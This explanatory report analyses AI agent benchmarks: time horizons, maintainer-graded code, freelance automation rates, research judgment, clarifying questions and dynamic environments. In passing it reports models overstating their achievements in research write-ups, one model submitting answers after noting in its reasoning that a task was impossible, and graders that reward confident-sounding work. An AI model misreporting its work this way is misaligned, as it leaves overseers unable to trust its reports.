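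A time horizon describes what an agent can finish alone, so the type of fault matters more than the time needed to repair it. Bad formatting does the agent little harm, but a patch that breaks other code may ruin everything it does next. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that AI systems might need human conventions for documentation and code quality less than people do, since the same conventions help as projects become larger and more complex.

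### Turning maintainers' judgment into a benchmark

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, so Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, had them write down their standards in advance. For the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues divide the criteria into blockers, which would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, and lesser points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

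Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Another program runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. An AI model judges the patch's style and design against the maintainer's written criteria. The developers also checked the grading by trying to cheat it with deliberately bad solutions, and by writing unusual but valid ones to see whether it wrongly rejected them.

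Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October. It has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. Some criteria cover things the agent has to work out for itself, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the instructions don't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

These scores are not acceptance rates, but the share of patches that a maintainer could merge must be at least as high, because a patch that clears every blocker usually loses some points on the lesser criteria. By this reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 produced mergeable work at least 45.5% of the time on large tasks with demanding criteria. That is much better than the METR studies would suggest, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

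Eight models that scored between 44% and 55% on version 1.1 scored between 18% and 46% on version 2.0, with weaker models losing far more than the two leaders. A single downward adjustment for moving from lenient to strict grading would therefore be inaccurate for at least some of them. The tasks also became larger, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from stricter criteria.

No maintainer reads what the agents submit, so a patch can still pass with a fault that the criteria don't cover. In other cases, agents may face a higher standard than people did. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle problems in the merged code.

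### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark that judges work as a freelancer's client would, by looking at the finished product. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 real freelance projects in the benchmark, from 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on them. Human judges compare an agent's work with what the professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good.

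In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes the numbers from Anthropic's comparisons.

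The agents' working conditions improved as well, which makes it hard to say how much of the rise came from better models. In the tests of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent opened the files and checked them against the client's brief, and the first agent revised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved results but doesn't say by how much. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of the other two models, to cover its higher prices.

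Lack of revision can't be the main reason for failure, because Fable 5 fell short on about five projects in six even with an AI critic. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's version had crude prongs that a jeweller would notice. But an AI critic is a poor substitute for the client, since it may miss the same faults as the agent it is checking.

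The Center for AI Safety found evidence of this when it tried to replace the human judges with an AI model. It first adjusted the AI judge to match the overall human acceptance rate for four older models. On newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did, 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

Such a judge can miss flaws like those in one bathroom design. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a malformed, untextured shape. Seeing this required opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI models are still bad at. FrontierCode's AI grader has an easier task because it reads code and answers a specific question about it.

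*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the projects as well defined and fairly self-contained, so an automation rate of 100% would still leave out much of what freelancers do. The human level is also below 100%, because a second professional would not match the first on every project.

The projects are long, with a median of 11.5 hours of professional work according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. When the Center for AI Safety plotted earlier models' success against human working time, the line was flat or rose slightly. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Fable 5.2's 41.3% therefore doesn't imply that its horizon on such work is a little under 11.5 hours. The conversion rule divides by β, so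 it can't produce a discount where success doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

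## What changes when feedback is slow or success is a matter of judgment?

AI agents do best when they can check their work easily and often. In a 2026 study, a leading model chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts when it could see the results as it went. In another study, models chose between research proposals without testing them, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agents that can't check their work may not notice their mistakes. They have probably also had less practice at work that is hard to check, because developers can most easily train models on problems that a program can grade.

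### How a cheap check extends an agent's reach

One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The agent gets good feedback because it can time the tool after each change and detect even small gains. It keeps the changes that speed the tool up, undoes the others, and tries something else.

A simple model shows how much the spacing of such checks matters. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps. A check reveals whether a stretch of work contains a mistake but not where, so the agent redoes the whole stretch after a failed check. A stretch of k steps is correct with probability 0.98^k, so the agent needs 1/0.98^k attempts on average.

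| Steps between checks | Chance that a stretch is right | Steps worked per finished step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 |
| 200 | 2% | 57 |

The agent's error rate is the same in every row. When its work is checked every ten steps, it does about a fifth more work than it would without mistakes. When its work is checked every 200 steps, it almost never finishes. Error messages reduce the extra work because an agent that can locate the mistake can fix that step and keep the rest.

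On some work no check ever comes, and the agent has to catch its own mistakes. Suppose it catches a share c of them, and any mistake it misses ruins the result. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − 0.02(1 − c))^n, which falls to one half at about

n = 0.69 / (0.02(1 − c))

That is about 350 steps if the agent catches 90% of its mistakes, and about 70 if it catches half. Losing a good check could therefore cut the longest job the agent can manage to a fifth of its length, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

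The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant failure rate could explain METR's time horizons, but when researchers fit failure rates to agents' results, the rate falls as a task goes on. There is also reason to expect it to rise, because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a record full of its own errors may make further errors more likely. Agents often persist with a failing approach too, which does more damage when they can't see from a score that it is failing.

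People also take longer when they can't check their work quickly, which partly offsets the effect on time horizons. Suppose that without a test suite, the longest job an agent can manage is a fifth as long as before, but people take twice as long on each job because they have to check everything by hand. Job length is measured by how long people take, so each job now counts as twice as long, and the agent's horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.5 rather than five. Slow feedback therefore shortens the horizon only to the extent that it hurts agents more than people.

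Experienced programmers often sense that a design will cause trouble before any test fails, and an agent that lacks this sense relies more on tests.

The form of the feedback matters as well as its speed. A score that changes in small increments can guide an agent towards a solution, while a pass-or-fail result doesn't show progress until the agent has nearly solved the task. If the number of checks is limited, the agent has to choose which guesses to test. Even a precise score that the agent can check as often as it likes can mislead it if the best solution needs a different approach, because the agent would first have to abandon work that has been scoring well.

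### Why training favours checkable work

To train a model by reinforcement learning, developers need a way to score an enormous number of attempts. The scoring can be imperfect, but the cost of training rises steeply as the scoring gets worse.

Suppose a grader marks attempts as pass or fail and is right with probability a, making its mistakes at random. If two ways of working have true success rates that differ by δ, their average grades differ by only (2a − 1)δ. The number of attempts it takes to tell them apart depends on the square of that difference, so when success rates are near one half, it grows by a factor of about

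1/(2a − 1)²

With a grader that is right 90% of the time, developers need about 1.6 times as many attempts as with a perfect one. With a grader that is right 60% of the time, they need 25 times as many. They might be able to run that many attempts on programming exercises that take minutes, but hardly on research projects whose value becomes clear only after two years.

Random grading errors average out, but if a grader consistently scores confident writing higher, training will produce confident writing, and more attempts will strengthen that tendency. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects had a related weakness, since it accepted newer models' work more than twice as often as people did. A model trained against such a judge could earn high scores for work with faults that the judge misses.

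*three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on LessWrong, sets out a pessimistic argument about research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. The essay says this argument is common among researchers. According to this argument, even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter, and only time and the idea's effect on the world can show it. Grading by AI models, human preferences or simulated research would therefore be no substitute for seeing that effect.

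However, slow feedback can't be an absolute barrier, because people develop research taste despite it. A scientist may see only a few dozen of their own projects through to a clear outcome, so they must also be learning from quicker signals, such as a supervisor's doubts, an experiment that fails within a week, or the history of other people's ideas. Developers could try to train models on the same signals, and the published record contains many old ideas whose outcomes are already known. The argument is more convincing as a reason why progress in research taste might be slower and more expensive than progress in programming.

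The effect of slow or subjective feedback depends largely on whether a model's skill at checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers this the central question raised by METR's latest results. If a model trained on programming and mathematics also becomes better at planning a study, developers may not need a separate training signal for planning.

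### Where agents are strongest

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says agents are strongest on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require many new ideas. By this account, a task can be hard for agents even when success is easy to check. Inventing a better way to train AI models, for instance, may come with an exact score but still require a new idea.

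The 2026 search for features that make METR's tasks hard for AI included a version of this account and found no clear support for it, but the tasks may have been too similar to one another to test it. Another approach is to compare task suites. Agents reach much longer horizons on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch AI, than on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR has suggested two possible reasons: MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification to check their work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar tasks.

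These reasons match the two ways feedback can matter, during the task and in training, and the benchmark result can't separate them. A precise specification also removes doubt about what the requester wants, which would help even an agent that never checked its work. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by hiding the tests on familiar tasks, or by writing equally exact specifications for work that models have rarely been trained on.

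The answer matters for forecasts. If agents mainly lack practice, developers can create more training problems in the neglected fields, and horizons there might rise quickly. If agents mainly need a way to check their work as they go, practice will help less, because a five-year study will still take years to produce results.

### METR's first judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers abilities that could speed up AI research and development. According to its title, these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR included longer tasks with automatic checks and others in which success is a matter of judgment.

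In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Those two statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if a design can barely meet METR's standard and still not be something a researcher would adopt. Faisal reads the result as promising but not usable. On that reading, models improved noticeably at the task within a year but had not yet produced anything METR wanted.

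In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This ability is hard to train directly because no program can supply the correct scores. An agent working without anything to check its work needs a similar ability, since it would have to judge the quality of its own reasoning.

Neither result can be converted into a time horizon, because METR had too few judgment tasks to fit a curve. A run of failures also leaves the success rate very uncertain. If staff rejected all 20 designs, for example, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, or it could be one in a thousand. For an agent that succeeds half the time on tidy tasks of the same length, the conversion rule would give a discount of about eight if the rate were 14% and about 3,000 if it were one in a thousand.

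The measurements on tidy tasks have also become less certain. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Any error in them would carry over to a discount calculated from the working-week horizon.

Matt Putz of METR, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks that depend on judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned what AI benchmarks measure, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

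### When a model can see the results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment separately from programming skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so being a better programmer gave a model no advantage.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score.

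This is a strong result because the comparison is with the best expert on each task, though there are only eight tasks. The set-up also suits an agent that learns by trial and error. A poor choice wastes some computing power, but the model can use the result to decide what to try next. It can do well by making reasonable guesses and correcting them quickly, even if its first guess is worse than an expert's.

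### When it has to choose in advance

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models read 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and picked the better one in each pair, with no opportunity to run experiments. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. On a scale where random guessing scores zero and a human scores one, the model scores 0.37.

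The 60% score may overstate the best model's ability. Random guessing would match the labels on 55 or more of the 92 pairs about one time in 25, and 60% was the best score among several models, any of which could have been lucky. The shortfall against humans is clearer, because a model as accurate as the human estimate would be very unlikely to score as low as 60%.

Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation for a low score only if a model matches 36 or fewer labels. A model whose low score wasn't due to luck would consistently favor the proposals that experts liked less, perhaps because it favored some quality that the experts didn't. Either way, the newer models showed no sign of the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn found.

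Weak judgment of this kind limits what an agent can gain from extra attempts. Suppose it writes two proposals, each of which has a chance p of being good, and picks the better one with probability a when only one of them is good. The chance that it ends up with a good proposal is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If p, the chance that a single proposal is good, is 30%, writing two and choosing between them with 60% accuracy raises the chance to only 34%. Choosing with 77% accuracy raises it to 41%, and an exact check would raise it to 51%. Agents can make up for unreliable ideas by producing many of them when the work is checkable, but on work like this most of that benefit disappears unless a person chooses.

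The experts' labels are opinions, because nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which succeed. A human who matches the labels 77% of the time may share the experts' habits as well as their insight. The test therefore shows that models' research judgment differs from the experts', but it is weaker evidence that the models' judgment is worse.

### When the task calls for a new idea

Models sometimes fail even when they can get feedback. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%.

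These models received plenty of results as they worked, as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, but they had to find a particular kind of improvement that was not in their training. This fits Greenblatt's condition about new ideas better than it fits an account based on feedback alone. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better, so knowing the idea evidently helped, but they still had difficulty turning it into a result and did not fully solve the task.

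The two studies also used different standards. Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model with experts who attempted the same tasks, while Epoch AI compared models with a method that had already succeeded, presumably after many researchers across the field had tried other ideas that failed. A single expert with the same budget might also have fallen well short of that method. The 15% and 2% therefore show how far the models were from a notable human discovery, and they can't be compared directly with the factor of 2.3.

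The models overstated what they had achieved in their write-ups. This weakens feedback, because a check helps only if the agent reads the result correctly, and the simple model of checks and mistakes leaves that out. It also creates work for people, who can't rely on the agent's account and have to inspect the experiments themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closer to ordinary research by giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had originally studied the questions then judged the results and rejected both.

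Two rejections are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. An agent whose work deserved acceptance half the time would still have both results rejected one time in four. It is more informative that the engineering was completed but the research was still not good enough. While working, an agent can check whether its code runs, but it gets no comparable signal about whether an experiment answers the question or whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

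A similar difficulty may affect more routine work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

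## What changes when instructions are incomplete?

AI agents often guess when they should ask. When researchers removed one or two details from the instructions for tasks that agents could usually do, success rates fell sharply. Letting the agents ask questions recovered between a fifth and a little over half of the loss. The best models of late 2026 are much better at asking than those of early 2026, at least in tests where a simulated colleague knows every answer and replies immediately.

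### Look it up, ask or guess

An agent with incomplete instructions first has to notice that something is missing. Many agents miss the gap because they fill it with a plausible assumption and carry on. An agent that notices can look for the answer in its files, ask someone, or guess.

Suppose a guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. The expected loss from guessing is (1 − p)L, so the agent should ask when

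(1 − p)L > c

For example, suppose a client wants a report on "the last quarter", and the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that this means the calendar quarter. If a wrong guess would waste an hour of the client's time, guessing would waste 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the client can answer in two minutes. If the agent were 99% sure, guessing would waste 36 seconds on average, and the agent should guess.

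When an agent interrupts someone with a question, that person has to spend time answering. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, also consider the delay while the work waits for a reply and the trust an agent loses by asking too much.

The rule depends on the agent estimating p accurately. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure will follow the rule and still guess too often. The problem is worse when a task has several gaps. With four gaps and an 80% chance of guessing each correctly, the agent gets all four right only 41% of the time.

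### Removing details from complete instructions

Pu and colleagues built their test, published in February 2026, from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use the right software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents repair real code. They picked tasks on which agents did reasonably well with complete instructions, so that later failures would mostly be due to the missing details.

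An AI model first reads the instructions and marks each piece of information that it could remove. It labels the piece as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or background context, then rates it 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The two ratings give a priority for removal:

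priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1, because the task fails without it and the agent cannot work it out. The name of an input file scores 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents.

The model then rewrites the instructions without the chosen pieces. One office task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. The rewritten version can leave out the colour or ask for "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". In a trial on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the versions with deleted details but only 19% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads a model to make a confident assumption, while an obviously missing detail may lead it to ask a question. Their final benchmark uses only versions with one or two pieces deleted.

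Finally, agents attempt each version several times, and the results determine its class:

| Class | Result of the attempts |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All of them fail |
| Divergent | At least one succeeds, but they end in different states |
| Benign | They reliably succeed and end in the same state |

Deleting a detail sometimes produces a different but complete task. If "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that finds every user has followed its instructions. When all attempts fail in the same way, an AI judge checks whether the deletion has created a new task, and the researchers discard the version if it has.

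The final benchmark has 285 versions. The researchers chose its mix of classes, and the overall success rates depend partly on that choice. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions are outcome-critical, compared with 31% of those from SWE-Bench Pro.

### How much does a question restore?

Pu and colleagues tested models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in late 2025. In some runs, agents could question a simulated user who had the original instructions. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the models.

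| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

Most of the loss came from the outcome-critical versions. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of these without questions and 70% with them. It solved 90% of the benign versions without questions. The gap between outcome-critical and benign versions is partly due to how they are defined, since a version counts as outcome-critical only if agents failed it in the sorting trials.

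Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve. But asking more often didn't always bring a much larger gain. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts and gained 6.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% and gained 4.8.

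Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user doesn't want to be interrupted. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help. It asked 124 when they described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. The gain in its average partial-credit score was 26 points with the first description and 17 with the second.

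### Turning the drop into a discount

The SWE-Bench Pro result is the best candidate for a discount, because the usual β of 0.6 also comes mainly from software tasks. The conversion rule needs the success rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, at least one of three succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)³. A rate of 91% over three attempts then corresponds to 55% for one attempt, and 73% corresponds to 35%. The log-odds are 0.21 and −0.60, which gives

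log₂ h − log₂ h′ = (0.21 + 0.60)/0.6 ≈ 1.35

When instructions are incomplete, the agent's calculated effective horizon is about 2.5 times shorter if it can't ask clarifying questions and about 2 times shorter if it can.

Attempts at the same task are not really independent, since an agent that fails once because of a gap in the instructions will often fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case where all three attempts always have the same result, the single-attempt rates are 91% and 73%, and the discount without questions rises to 4.6. The discount also depends on the mix of classes. On MCP-Atlas, which has a larger share of outcome-critical versions, assuming independent attempts gives a discount of about 13. That is probably too high, because tasks qualified only if three of the five models had already solved them, which guaranteed those models a perfect score with complete instructions.

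People would also do worse with these instructions. Nobody can guess an exact colour code, so part of the discount without questions comes from tasks that had become impossible. The discount of two, with questions allowed, is fairer because a person at work can usually ask. Even that may be too high, since the researchers didn't time people on the incomplete versions. If finding the missing detail made each task take people 50% longer, the discount would shrink from two to 1.3.

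The gaps are also artificial, because an AI model made them by deleting details from instructions written to be complete. People who write vague requests tend to omit what they think is obvious or what they haven't decided yet, and either kind of gap could be easier or harder for an agent to handle than a random deletion.

### How soon must an answer arrive?

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

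V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and C(t), which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the agent's actions already depend on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

A study from May 2026 ran four models on 84 of LHAW's incomplete versions from all three benchmarks, though one model attempted only MCP-Atlas. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing detail at a fixed point, set as a share of the actions the model usually needed with complete instructions. The table again counts success in at least one of three attempts.

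| When the answer arrived | MCP-Atlas, missing goal | MCP-Atlas, missing input | SWE-Bench Pro, missing goal | SWE-Bench Pro, missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

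On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as doing so at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. These tasks took only six to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet and the agents assumed the wrong file format. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again. Missing inputs did less damage, because agents could sometimes find the right source by looking around.

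In Gulati and colleagues' software tasks, agents whose instructions lacked a goal succeeded 71% of the time when the answer came at the 90% mark and 46% when it never came. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Late answers may still have helped because code is easy to revise. But a few of the software tasks took only a single action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment, which makes timing look less important than it is.

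The samples are small. The MCP-Atlas results for missing goals come from 18 pairings of a model with a task version, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a fall from 14 successes to nine. In the researchers' significance tests, an answer reliably helped only on outcome-critical versions with a missing goal or constraint, and only up to the 30% mark.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which agents could decide whether to ask questions. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, these questions came too late, but timing made no reliable difference on the office tasks, where agents usually failed even with complete instructions.

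### Working it out without asking

Sometimes an agent can find the missing information by looking for it. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare each result with a professional's work on the same task. The instructions are normally precise, but Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also tested a version with instructions 42% as long. The shorter instructions left out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result.

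GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions and especially struggled to work out the context. It couldn't ask anyone questions, so the experiment tests how well it could search for or guess the missing information. The experiment covers only one model, from 2025, and doesn't show how much worse people would have done with the same instructions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has results for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, but only on the standard tasks with full instructions.

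### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps become apparent only after work begins. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), human experts put three to five such gaps into each of 300 tasks, half in programming and half in querying databases. A value may be missing, a phrase may have several meanings, or two requirements may conflict. For instance, one database task uses the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the instructions alone.

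The agent can question a simulated colleague, who gives an answer only if the question targets one of the gaps. Any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question". The benchmark scores questions on recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves, and precision, the share of its questions that target a gap. A combined score, Ask-F1, is low if either is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

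An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The next table shows how often models from early 2026 solved a task at least once in three attempts, first when they were given all the answers and then when they had to ask for them.

| Model | Database, answers supplied | Database, must ask | Programming, answers supplied | Programming, must ask |
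|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The drops are so large partly because the agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent resolves 61% of gaps and a task has four independent ones, it would resolve all four 14% of the time. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

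The two GPT models averaged between one and two questions per task, which was rarely enough because each question can resolve at most one gap. Opus 4.6 had a different weakness: it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

Training can improve the questions a model asks when instructions are incomplete. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although there were only 30 test tasks in each field.

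### Have newer models become better at asking?

Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.6, 10% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These appear to be shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 scored only 24% in the original paper, so the test conditions may have changed, and the leaderboard's scores are best compared with one another.

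Better programming can't explain most of the rise. GPT-5.4 could already solve 67% of the programming tasks and 86% of the database tasks when it was given the missing information, so lacking that information was its main obstacle. Practice on the benchmark might explain some of the rise, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Progress has also been uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 32%, below the earlier GPT-5.5's 40%.

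A model could raise its success rate by asking more questions as well as by asking better ones, because a task solved after 50 questions counts the same as one solved after five. The agents' instructions also mention that a knowledgeable colleague is available and tell them to ask when they can't find something out. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that newer models can get missing information from someone who has it, but weaker evidence that they can judge when a question is worth the interruption.

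Scale AI, whose researchers built both LHAW and HiL-Bench, points out that in real work the missing information may be in someone's head or in an undocumented decision. HiL-Bench requires every gap to have a single exact answer, which the simulated colleague supplies immediately. A real colleague might take two days to reply, or two managers might disagree. A client may not know what they want until they see a draft, so the agent might do best to make a rough version quickly and show it to them, which neither benchmark allows.

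## What changes when the environment moves or mistakes cannot be undone?

AI agents do worse when their surroundings change while they work. On a simulated phone, GPT-5 completed 69% of ordinary tasks but 40% of those in which new events required a change of plan. It failed every task in a group with tight timing, largely because it thought for too long. Mistakes that can't be undone are a greater threat on long jobs, but few studies let agents make them. Some weaknesses of this kind have shrunk quickly. In March 2026, leading models scored under 1% on unfamiliar games whose goals players have to discover. By November, the best model scored 79% on the standard setup.

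### Events, other people and permanent actions

A plan can go out of date because of events the agent didn't cause, such as a meeting that moves or a supplier that runs out of stock. Suppose a plan rests on ten facts, each with a 1% chance of changing in any hour. All ten still hold after one hour about 90% of the time, but after a 40-hour working week only 2% of the time. On long tasks, an agent therefore has to keep rechecking the facts its plan rests on. Working faster also helps, because if the agent does the same work in eight hours, the chance that nothing has changed is 45%.

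Other people are harder to plan for because their behaviour depends on what the agent does. A negotiator who receives a generous first offer may ask for more. Trial and error works well for making a program faster, since the program doesn't change its behaviour in response, but it works less well against a rival who also learns from each attempt.

Some actions also can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make someone forget an email they have read. METR's 2025 list of messy features includes all three difficulties, though METR's tasks contained little of each.

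### A phone whose clock keeps running

Meta introduced the Gaia2 benchmark in *ARE* (2025) to test agents in an environment that changes even when they do nothing. Each scenario takes place on a simulated phone with 12 apps and a fictional user's messages, contacts and calendar. The clock keeps running while the model generates its next action, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass before it acts. A program checks every action that changes something on the phone, but agents can look up information as often as they like.

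*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents 800 scenarios, written by people and divided into five groups. Two further groups reuse 160 of these scenarios under harder conditions. The table gives the paper's results, which cover no model newer than GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Group | Example or condition | GPT-5, high reasoning | Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
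| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69% | 62% | 39% |
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is unclear or contradictory, and ask | 52% | 27% | 18% |
| Adaptability | Change a calendar entry if a friend suggests another time | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Time | Order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0% | 9% | 7% |
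| Noise | Earlier scenarios with tool failures and irrelevant events | 35% | 31% | 20% |
| Agent2Agent | Earlier scenarios with other AI agents operating the apps | 18% | 33% | 20% |

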